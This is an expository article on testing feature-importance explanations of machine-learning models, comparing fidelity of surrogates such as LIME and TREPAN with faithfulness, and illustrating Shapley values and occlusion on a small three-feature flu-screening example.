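# Fidelity and faithfulness: how feature-importance explanations are tested

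## Importance scores, surrogates and a small example model

A feature-importance explanation of a machine-learning model's prediction is a list of numbers, one for each feature of the input (such as a word, a pixel or a column in a table). Each number measures how much that feature contributed to the prediction. Researchers also call the list an attribution, or a saliency map when the features are pixels. Dozens of methods produce these lists, and they often disagree, so people need a way to test them. The first tests measured fidelity, which is how closely a simple stand-in for the model matches the model's outputs. Later tests, for explanations that are not stand-ins, try to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does for a given input.

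Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, give a small example from the passenger list of the Titanic. Their model predicts a 67% chance of survival for one passenger, compared with 32% for passengers in general. The explanation gives a large positive score to being female, a negative score to travelling third class, and a slightly negative score to being an adult. A negative score means that the feature counts against the prediction of survival.

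That model was easy to explain because it was a Naive Bayes classifier, whose equation splits into one term per feature. The equation of a deep neural network doesn't split like that, and its internal numbers mean very little to a person. A common way to explain such a model is to treat it as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. This works for any type of model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted a black-box method partly because it could also explain classifiers that nobody has invented yet.

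An explanation accounts for a single output number, the model score. For a classifier, this is usually the probability that the model assigns to the class it predicts. Each class of interest needs its own explanation. Some methods use the raw number that a network computes just before converting its outputs into probabilities. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred the raw number for generating images typical of a class, because the probability of one class can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall.

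Explanations can be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature that matters a great deal across the model may not matter for a particular input, and vice versa. To give a global view, they pick a handful of representative inputs and explain each one. Faithfulness metrics deal almost entirely with local explanations.

### Why nobody can look up the true importances

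Testing an explanation would be simple if there were a correct list of importance scores to compare it with. A linear model nearly provides one, because its output is a weighted sum of the features, but there is more than one way to turn the weights into importance scores. Simonyan and colleagues take the size of each weight as the importance of its pixel. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, multiply each weight by the difference between the feature's value and its average, so a feature with a large weight and an average value gets a score of zero. In a non-linear model, the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, so there is no single weight to use.

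People can't supply the list either. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a photograph of a car on a road. A person who marks the evidence for "car" will draw a box around the car. If the model relied on the road, an explanation that highlights the road is correct, but comparing it with the box would penalize it. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, separate the two meanings of "ground truth" that this comparison confuses. The term can mean the features that really determine the right label, or the features that influence the model's output, sensibly or not. An explanation should be judged by the second meaning.

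Some researchers build artificial tasks in which they can compute the true importances, but they first have to decide what importance means. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues erase one part of a synthetic picture of a bird, such as the wings, and take the fall in the model's score as that part's true importance. For tables of numbers, they lower the feature by one step out of a hundred instead of erasing it, which measures something slightly different. Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, works with logical formulas and uses "responsibility", which gives a feature partial credit if it would become decisive once some other features had changed. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes a test without ground truth, in which a good explanation picks out the features most predictive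 of the model's outputs.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that there is no ground-truth attribution and that it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting methods is correct. They illustrate this with a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. They apply integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from a chosen starting input to the actual one. The features get half the credit each if the line starts at (0, 0), but the second feature gets all of it if the line starts at (1, 0), even though the model and the prediction are the same. Disagreement is also common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

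### Scores from a surrogate, and scores without one

One way to get importance scores is to build a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the one being explained and that people can read in its place. The best-known example is LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues. It randomly switches off parts of the input, records the model's score each time, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original input. The linear model's coefficients are the importance scores. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and "sneeze" and "headache" get positive scores while "no fatigue" gets a negative one.

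Other methods compute scores without training a surrogate. The oldest ones for image networks use gradients. Simonyan and colleagues take the derivative of the model score with respect to every pixel, which needs only one backward pass through the network. The prediction is most sensitive to small changes in pixels with large gradients (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026).

Such maps tend to be noisy. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses gradients at a late layer of the network, where the units respond to larger things such as parts of objects. It averages the gradients over each of the layer's feature maps to get one weight per map, adds the weighted maps together and keeps only the positive values. This gives a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells in two of the paper's networks. Both gradient methods need access to the inside of the model.

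In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used occlusion to find which regions of an image mattered to a classifier. They moved a grey square across the image and looked for places where covering a region lowered the classifier's score. The same method works for any kind of data. One replaces a feature with something neutral, called the replacement value, and measures how far the model's score falls.

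Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Applied to a model, the method starts from an input with every feature removed, adds the features back one by one, and credits each with the change it causes in the model's output. It averages each feature's credit over all possible orders. The exact calculation covers every subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra feature, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate the average from a sample of orders.

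RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, applies thousands of random masks to an image, one at a time, and records the model's score for each. A pixel's importance is the average score over the masks that leave it visible. Like occlusion and Shapley values, RISE needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

These two groups partly overlap. Lundberg and Lee treat any explanation whose scores add up to the model's output as a small linear model, and they prove that a LIME-style regression with the right weights returns exactly the Shapley values. But gradient maps and RISE maps are not fitted to reproduce the model's outputs, and they make no predictions of their own.

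### The example model

Three features are enough to show why testing these scores is hard. Take the model

m(x) = 0.1 + 0.6·max(x1, x2) + 0.2·x3

where each feature is either 1 (yes) or 0 (no), and max(x1, x2) is the larger of the first two. It may help to think of a screening tool for flu, with x1 for a fever that the patient reports, x2 for a fever that the nurse measures, and x3 for a headache. The model score is the probability of flu. Either sign of fever raises it by 0.6, but the second sign adds nothing to the first.

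The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), with a score of 0.9. Removing a feature means setting it to the replacement value 0. Three yes-or-no features give eight possible inputs, so a table can list the model's score for every input.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
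| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

This model's formula is fully visible, but two standard methods give different importance scores for the same output. Explanation A is the set of Shapley values, and explanation B is the set of scores from removing one feature at a time.

For explanation B, removing x1 changes the input to (0, 1, 1) and the score is still 0.9, so x1 gets 0. Removing x2 changes the input to (1, 0, 1) and the score is again 0.9, so x2 also gets 0. Removing x3 lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7, so x3 gets 0.2. Explanation B is therefore (0, 0, 0.2).

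For A, we start from (0, 0, 0) and switch the features on one at a time. We can do this in six orders. Each row of the next table is one order, and it shows how much the model score rises when each feature is switched on.

| Order | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
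| x3, x2, x1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Whichever of x1 and x2 is added first is credited with the whole 0.6. Each is added before the other in half of the orders, so explanation A is (0.3, 0.3, 0.2).

The usual formula gives the same answer by summing over subsets. For feature i, it adds up how much the score rises when i joins each set S of the other features, weighting each rise by |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!, where n is the number of features and |S| is the size of the set. For x1, the possible sets are the empty set, {x2}, {x3} and {x2, x3}. The rises are 0.6, 0, 0.6 and 0, the weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the total is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Explanation B uses only the last set, which contains all the other features. This is why Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as a Shapley estimate made from a single subset.

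### Why both explanations are reasonable

Some researchers regard B's zeros as a mistake. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use almost the same example, the logical expression "1 OR 1". If either value is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1, so both values look irrelevant. They call this conclusion incorrect, and their own method gives the two values equal positive shares. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe the same problem in a small network and call it saturation. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output unchanged. The gradient there is also zero, so gradient methods miss both inputs.

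The Shapley values also account for the whole gap between the full input's 0.9 and the empty input's 0.1, since the entries of A sum to 0.8. B accounts for only 0.2 of it. Shapley values are the only way of dividing the gap that always adds up to the whole gap, treats interchangeable features alike, gives nothing to a feature that never has any effect, and is additive (the shares for the sum of two models are the sums of the shares for each model).

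People seem to like this way of sharing credit. Lundberg and Lee told 52 participants about three men whose joint earnings depended on the best score any of them got on a set of questions. The men scored 5, 4 and 0, and together they earned $5. The participants' most common division of the money was much closer to the Shapley values of $3, $2 and $0 than to the results of the other methods in the study. Crediting each man with the money that would be lost without him would give $1 to the first and nothing to the others, leaving $4 unclaimed. The study is decent evidence about what people think is fair, but weaker evidence about what an explanation of a model should contain, because someone who wants to predict the model's behaviour isn't necessarily trying to be fair to its features.

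B is right for some purposes. If the nurse's thermometer is broken, someone may want to know whether the flu score depends on that one reading. It doesn't, and B gives the reading a 0, whereas someone relying on A's 0.3 would think it does. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also use B's rule to compute the true importances of bird parts, so a benchmark that applied it to this model would mark A as wrong. Kelly's responsibility would not fully match either rule, because it gives each value in "1 OR 1" one half, although removing either changes nothing.

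The eight outputs show where each list goes wrong. Removing x1 alone leaves the model score unchanged, as B predicts. A gives x1 a score of 0.3, but switching x1 changes the model score by either 0.6 or nothing. Removing x1 and x2 together lowers the model score by 0.6, from 0.9 to 0.3. The entries for these two features add up to 0.6 in A and zero in B. A list with one number per feature cannot record that x1 and x2 can each substitute for the other, so A splits their joint effect evenly and B leaves it out. The two lists also rank the features in opposite orders, with x3 last in A and first in B.

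## Fidelity: how well a surrogate imitates the model

A surrogate makes predictions of its own, so there is a direct way to test it: give the surrogate and the model the same inputs, and count how often they give the same answer. That share is the surrogate's fidelity. For a classifier f, a surrogate g and n test cases,

fidelity = (number of cases where g(x) = f(x)) / n

This formula doesn't use the true answers, so a surrogate gets as much credit for copying a wrong prediction as for copying a right one, and measuring fidelity doesn't require labelled data.

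Fidelity comes from rule extraction, research on turning trained neural networks into if-then rules. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first method to 1988. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, illustrates the task with a tiny network that has five yes-or-no inputs, x1 to x5, with weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. The network adds up the weights of the inputs that are on and outputs yes if the total is above 9. One rule for this network is "if x1 and x2 are on and x5 is off, the answer is yes", because 6 + 4 is already above 9 and x3 and x4 can't lower the total. Three such rules describe the network exactly.

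Describing a network exactly with rules becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A rule can require each input to be on, require it to be off, or leave it out, so n inputs allow 3ⁿ rules, or about 3.5 billion for 20 inputs. The early methods limited the search, and Craven points out that one of them could accept rules that the network didn't follow. Extracted rules were therefore approximations, and people needed to know how good they were.

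Towell and Shavlik (1993) reported in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* that their rules came close to the network's accuracy. Comparing accuracy is a looser test than fidelity, because two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of cases.

### How TREPAN grew a tree from a network's answers

Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, stopped searching for rules and treated extraction as a learning problem, with the network as the teacher. Their next algorithm was TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used to produce decision trees. A decision tree is a flow chart of tests in which every path ends in a predicted class. TREPAN treats the network as a black box and works as follows:

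1. Run every training example through the network, and replace the example's true label with the network's answer.
2. Start with a tree that has a single node and gives every case the same class.
3. Take the most promising node and collect the cases that reach it. If fewer than 1,000 training examples do, make up more cases. Each feature gets a random value that follows the training data, subject to the tests on the path to the node. The network then classifies the new cases.
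4. Find the test that best separates the classes at this node. The search starts from the best test on a single feature and tries adding conditions to it, which gives an "m-of-n" test. A case passes if at least m of the n conditions hold.
5. Add a child node for each outcome of the test. If the network almost certainly puts every case at a child in the same class, that child is finished. Otherwise it joins the queue of nodes to expand.
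6. Go back to step 3, until the queue is empty or the tree reaches its size limit (15 tests in these experiments).

Ordinary tree-learning algorithms split the data at each test, so they choose the tests near the bottom of the tree using very few examples. TREPAN avoids this problem because it can always make up more cases and use the network to label them.

Fidelity decides which node is the most promising in step 3. TREPAN gives each node N in the queue the score

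reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N))

where reach(N) is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity(N) is the estimated share of those cases on which the tree currently agrees with the network. The product is the share of all cases that reach this node and get a different answer from the tree than from the network. Suppose that 40% of cases reach one node, where the tree agrees with the network 90% of the time, and 10% reach another, where it agrees half the time. The scores are 0.04 and 0.05, so TREPAN expands the second node first, even though far fewer cases go there.

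The made-up cases follow the training data instead of covering all possible inputs evenly because, Craven explains, a small tree usually can't match a network everywhere, so it should match the network where real cases are likely to fall. Partly for the same reason, he measures fidelity on real cases that TREPAN never saw. A fidelity of 95% therefore applies to one population of inputs, and it could be much lower for another.

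Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where gene copying starts), recognising protein-coding DNA, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. For comparison, they ran C4.5 and ID2-of-3, which learn decision trees directly from the data. All figures are percentages of test cases.

| Data set | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN accuracy | Network accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | C4.5 accuracy |
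|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 94.1 | 81.8 | 84.5 | 74.6 | 71.0 |
| Promoters | 85.7 | 87.6 | 90.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
| Protein coding | 92.4 | 91.4 | 94.1 | 90.9 | 90.3 |
| Voting | 95.9 | 90.8 | 92.2 | 87.8 | 89.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the trees learned from the data on all four tasks, significantly so on all but promoters. They were also small, with about 9 to 12 tests on average. For protein coding, TREPAN's tree had 10 tests, compared with 155 for C4.5's. In his thesis, Craven allowed up to 31 tests and collected at least 10,000 cases at each node. Fidelity on the same four tasks was somewhat higher there, between 89.1% and 96.8%.

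In the promoter row, the tree agreed with the true answers more often than with the network it was supposed to imitate. There are only two classes, so the tree and the network disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. They disagreed on 14.3% of cases, and the tree's error rate was 3 points higher than the network's, so the tree alone was wrong on 8.65% of cases and the network alone on 5.65%. The network's total error rate was 9.4%, so the tree gave the right answer on more than half of the network's mistakes. For the heart data, the same calculation shows that the tree was right and the network wrong on only 1.6% of cases. The network's error rate there was 15.5%, so the tree reproduced nearly all of its mistakes.

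### Four criteria, and Zhou's dilemma

Whether it is good for a tree to correct the network depends on what the tree is for, and the standard way of grading extracted rules left this open. It came from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, and had four criteria:

- Fidelity is the share of test cases on which the rules and the network give the same class.
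- Accuracy is the share of test cases on which the rules give the correct class.
- Consistency means that if someone trains the network again and extracts new rules, the new rules classify the test cases in the same way as the old ones.
- Comprehensibility is how easy the rules are to understand. In practice researchers count the rules and the conditions in each rule.

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, showed that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. His own algorithm produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy under one configuration, and the reverse under another, which raised the question of which to prefer.

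His proof adds one case, t, to the test set, and the network gets t wrong. The rules lose accuracy if they give the network's answer for t, and lose fidelity if they give the correct one. Several researchers had reported rules that were more accurate than their network. Those rules would have to lose accuracy to reach 100% fidelity, because rules with 100% fidelity have exactly the network's accuracy.

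The conflict is limited, though. Rules that were right on every case would still agree with the network wherever it was right, so their fidelity would equal the network's accuracy. The protein-coding network's accuracy is 94.1%, which is higher than TREPAN's fidelity on that task. Most of TREPAN's shortfall in fidelity there must have come from approximation errors rather than the dilemma.

Zhou concluded that the field had mixed up two goals. Some people use a neural network as a step towards a classifier that is both accurate and readable. Zhou argued that they should ignore fidelity, because the final rules don't need to resemble the network. People who want to understand the network itself should instead ignore accuracy, since rules that are more accurate than the network misdescribe it. Feature-importance explanations serve the second goal, so Zhou's argument supports judging them by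 fidelity.

Researchers have used this measure for decades. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 34 works that compare a surrogate's outputs with the model's, the earliest from 1995.

### When the outputs are numbers

Counting matches doesn't work if the model returns a number, such as a price or a probability, because the surrogate will almost never return exactly the same one. One can report the average squared difference between the two instead, or convert it to R²:

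R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ(f(x) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the model's average output, and both sums run over the test cases. R² is 1 if the surrogate matches the model perfectly, 0 if it does only as well as always predicting the model's average, and negative if it does worse. In *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023) instead divide each difference between the model's and surrogate's outputs by the larger of the two, average the results and subtract the average from 1.

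The flu model from the previous section shows how far apart the two kinds of fidelity can be. The linear surrogate with the smallest squared error over all eight inputs is

g(x) = 0.25 + 0.3·x1 + 0.3·x2 + 0.2·x3

| x1, x2, x3 | Model score | Surrogate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.3 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.7 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.7 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
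| 1, 1, 0 | 0.7 | 0.85 | −0.15 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.9 | 1.05 | −0.15 |

Suppose the clinic treats a score of 0.5 or more as flu. The model and the surrogate both classify the first two inputs as not flu and the other six as flu. They agree on all eight decisions, so fidelity is 100%.

The scores match less well. Every prediction is off by 0.15, so the squared differences add up to 8 × 0.0225 = 0.18. The model's average score is 0.65, and its squared distances from that average add up to 0.62. R² is therefore 1 − 0.18/0.62 = 0.71. For (1, 1, 1), the input we set out to explain, the surrogate gives a probability of 1.05, which is impossible.

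The perfect agreement also depends on the threshold. At 0.6 the surrogate agrees with the model on 6 of 8 decisions, and at 0.8 on only 5. Other surrogates also agree perfectly at 0.5. For example, a TREPAN-style tree with the single test "at least 1 of x1 and x2" matches the model on all eight decisions. The tree doesn't use the headache, while the linear surrogate gives it a coefficient of 0.2. Fidelity on decisions doesn't distinguish the two surrogates, because at 0.5 the headache changes the model's score but never its decision.

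Zhou's distinction also applies to numerical outputs. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the actual costs. The network's R² against the actual costs was 0.87. An ordinary linear regression trained directly on the costs reached 0.78, so it is a better choice than the surrogate for someone who wants a readable cost predictor. In another experiment, on Californian house prices, the network was clearly more accurate than the surrogate within the range of the training data, but the surrogate was more accurate for the highest incomes, which were outside that range. The surrogate's fidelity to the network was about 0.65 for those incomes and almost the same within the range.

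A surrogate with higher fidelity can also be harder to understand. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had GPT-6 Astra write surrogates for 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. The language model could only send inputs and read the predictions. Its surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a surrogate fitted by a human analyst. But the analyst's formula had 42 terms, while the language model's had a median of 128, including about 25 products of two features. I doubt many clinicians would find such formulas readable.

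### Local fidelity and LIME's objective

All the surrogates so far are global, meaning they imitate the model over a whole data set. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that a complex model may have no global surrogate that is both accurate and simple, and that an explanation of one prediction only needs to match the model near that input. They called this local fidelity. They also wrote that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, which is true if the surrogate is perfect. But a surrogate that agrees with the model on 95% of a data set could still disagree with it on every case close to a particular patient.

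Their method, LIME, finds its surrogate by solving

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the input to explain, and f is the model.
- G is the family of surrogates on offer, such as all linear models, and g is one member of it.
- πₓ(z) is the weight of an altered input z. It is larger the closer z is to x.
- L(f, g, πₓ) is the loss, which measures how badly g matches f near x.
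- Ω(g) is a penalty on complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model.
- ξ(x) is the resulting explanation.

For linear surrogates, the loss is a weighted sum of squared differences over a set of altered inputs:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance, and σ is the kernel width, which controls how quickly the weight falls as z moves away from x. The surrogate takes z′ as input instead of z. z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts of the original are still present, such as words in a text or patches of an image. To make each z, LIME picks at random how many parts to keep and then which ones. This representation limits what LIME can explain. For example, if a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", the presence or absence of particular patches can't explain the label.

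In the paper's experiments, the penalty Ω(g) is zero if the surrogate uses at most K features and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME chooses them with Lasso, a type of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then fits the chosen features' coefficients by least squares.

LIME maximizes local fidelity on the inputs it has sampled, within the cap. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits and showing the user the result, since a model can be too non-linear for any linear surrogate, even close to x. Later papers measure fidelity in different ways. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R² on inputs generated around x, while *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses the square root of the average squared error over 50,000 artificial inputs within a fixed radius. *Addressing Explainability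 of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) extends the idea to text and image generators. Its surrogate predicts how far the output will shift when someone changes the prompt, and fidelity is the accuracy of that prediction.

Each of these numbers depends on what counts as near. *Green LIME* (2025) calls the kernel width a critical choice, and *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's variants, covers several that set it automatically. One searches for a width that balances fidelity against stability (whether repeated runs give the same explanation).

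The flu model is small enough that we can show the effect of the kernel width using all eight inputs instead of a random sample. Let x = (1, 1, 1), and let D be the straight-line distance from x to an input, so D² is the number of features removed. Each removed feature then multiplies the input's weight by the same factor, and a smaller factor means a narrower kernel. The surrogate keeps a constant term and may use all three features.

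| Factor per removed feature | Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2 | Coefficient of x3 | Weighted average squared error | Weighted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no weighting) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0225 | 0.71 |
| 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0178 | 0.60 |
| 1/4 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.0092 | 0.54 |

The first row is the global surrogate again, and its coefficients are the scores in explanation A. (Equal weights give Shapley values for this model, but not for every model.) As the kernel narrows, the coefficients of x1 and x2 shrink towards zero, their value in explanation B. So the two explanations that disagreed in the previous section match the surrogate at opposite extremes of kernel width, and the width determines whether the headache ranks last, ties with the fevers or ranks first.

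The local fidelity figures don't show which kernel width is right. As the kernel narrows over this range, both the error and R² fall, so the narrowest of the three surrogates is the best by error and the worst by R². R² falls because it compares the error with how much the model's score varies, and the score varies less close to x.

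## The case against fidelity as a test of importance scores

Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2022), in *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, give two reasons why researchers looked for an alternative to fidelity. It was not user-centric, and it did not work for explanations that don't come from a surrogate. On their account, faithfulness metrics were the result. They make the argument in only a couple of sentences, and other critics have added complaints of their own. In full, the case against fidelity has four premises:

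1. Many importance scores come without a surrogate, so there are no predictions to compare with the model's.
2. Fidelity is an average over many cases, so it tells the reader of one explanation little about whether to rely on it.
3. A surrogate can match the model's outputs for different reasons.
4. Local fidelity depends on which altered inputs one samples and how one weights them.

If these four premises hold, importance scores need a test other than fidelity. Each premise is partly true. The one about different reasons is the strongest objection to fidelity, and the one about missing predictions is weaker than it first appears.

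### Explanations that make no predictions

A saliency map doesn't classify a photograph, so nobody can count how often it agrees with the network. But importance scores can be treated as predictions if we assume that removing a feature lowers the model score by that feature's importance, and that removing several features lowers it by the sum of their importances. Many methods already come close to this. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods all return the weights of a linear function that approximates the model near the input. The methods differ in how they alter the input and in what the linear function has to match. The table covers six of them.

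| Method | How it alters the input | What the linear function matches |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Removes random sets of features, with more weight on small changes | Model's outputs |
| Kernel SHAP (estimates Shapley values) | Removes sets of features, with weights from the Shapley formula | Model's outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time | Model's outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise to every feature | Model's gradients |
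| Plain gradients | Adds noise that shrinks to nothing | Model's gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Multiplies the whole input by a random number from 0 to 1 | Model's gradients |

A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, which is its list of weights. The weights that best match the model's gradients are therefore the average of those gradients over the altered inputs. As the noise shrinks to zero, that average becomes the gradient at the input. So even a plain gradient map is a linear surrogate without its constant term, which has to be supplied separately because matching gradients determines only the slopes.

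For the flu model, a natural starting value is 0.9, the score of the input (1, 1, 1). Explanation A, the Shapley values, was (0.3, 0.3, 0.2). Explanation B, from removing one feature at a time, was (0, 0, 0.2). Subtracting the scores of the missing features from 0.9 gives these predictions:

| x1, x2, x3 | Model score | Prediction from A | Prediction from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
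| 1, 1, 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

A form of fidelity can still be measured, but whether A or B does better depends on the measure. B is exactly right on six inputs and A on four. R² is higher for A (0.42 against −0.16) because B's two errors are large. The average size of the error is 0.15 for both.

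Researchers do use fidelity to grade importance scores. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (2024) treats the scores from LIME and SHAP (Lundberg and Lee's method for estimating Shapley values) as additive surrogates and computes their R² against the model. On a credit data set with interacting features, both reached only 0.6 to 0.7, while the paper's own method, which also scores combinations of features, reached 0.9. Infidelity, one of the faithfulness metrics, also checks explanations against changes in the model's score.

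The premise does hold for some methods. Han and colleagues list Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT (the method of Shrikumar and colleagues) among those that are not local linear approximations in their sense. A Grad-CAM map ranks regions of an image but doesn't specify how far the model's score should fall when one of them is removed. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) raises the related difficulty that many gradient methods in effect explain a surrogate that is never written down, which makes it hard to measure how far the surrogate's explanation is from the model's.

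### What an average tells the reader of one explanation

The complaint that fidelity isn't user-centric makes most sense for someone who has a single explanation. The linear surrogate for the flu model agreed with the model on all eight decisions at a threshold of 0.5, so its fidelity is 100%. A patient with both signs of fever will see a coefficient of 0.3 for reported fever, but the model's score would stay at 0.9 without that report. The patient couldn't learn this from the fidelity score.

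An average fidelity score can also hide that explanations are worse for some groups of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured the fidelity of global surrogates separately for each subgroup and found gaps of 0 to 13.5%. The subgroup with the worst explanations was not always the minority, so an auditor can't rely on checking only the minority.

Local fidelity answers part of the complaint, because it is measured for one input. But *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that one local explanation of a complex model reveals nothing tangible about how the model decides, unless one also knows that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. This objection applies to local explanations in general, and it gives some support to reporting fidelity. The paper's remedy is to supply more information than a single explanation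 at a single point, and a local fidelity figure does this by measuring how well the explanation holds across a set of neighbours.

Fidelity is more useful for ruling out an explanation than for confirming one. In work on linear surrogates, Eshbaugh trained a network on noisy data from the curve y = x·sin(x), for x between −4 and 4. The network learned the curve well, with an R² of 0.98. The linear surrogate had an R² of −0.01 against the network's predictions, which is no better than always predicting their average. Fidelity this low is enough to show that the surrogate's coefficient for x is worthless as an explanation.

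This is a good reason to show the figure to LIME's users, as Ribeiro and colleagues proposed. They also suggested using it to choose between types of surrogate, such as trees and linear models. A later review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), likewise recommends knowing the surrogate's fidelity before relying on LIME.

Passing a fidelity check isn't enough to validate importance scores. *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (2025) calls fidelity "a first sanity check" for a surrogate that imitates a group of forecasting models. The paper then reports a separate test of faithfulness, in which a feature with a known effect was added and that effect was compared with the surrogate's SHAP values, giving a correlation of 0.961.

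### The same outputs for different reasons

Suppose that in the clinic's records, the patients who report a fever are exactly those in whom the nurse measures one. Then x1 and x2 always agree, and only four of the eight possible inputs occur. Consider two surrogates:

g₁(x) = 0.1 + 0.6·x1 + 0.2·x3

g₂(x) = 0.1 + 0.6·x2 + 0.2·x3

On (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), g₁ and g₂ both give exactly the model's scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, so their fidelity is perfect by any measure. But g₁ makes the reported fever the most important feature and ignores the measured one, while g₂ does the reverse. Any other way of splitting the 0.6 between x1 and x2 fits just as well, even a coefficient of 1 for x1 and −0.4 for x2, which makes a measured fever count against flu.

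A defender of fidelity can argue that the fault lies in the data, because more varied inputs would distinguish the two surrogates. On the input (1, 0, 0), for example, where the model score is 0.7, g₁ gives 0.7 and g₂ gives 0.1. Two linear functions with the same outputs on all eight inputs must have the same coefficients. This reply is fair but limited. Over all eight inputs, g₁ and g₂ are each wrong by 0.6 on two, so fidelity reveals flaws in both but gives no basis for choosing between them. Features in real data are also often correlated, so few real cases could distinguish such surrogates.

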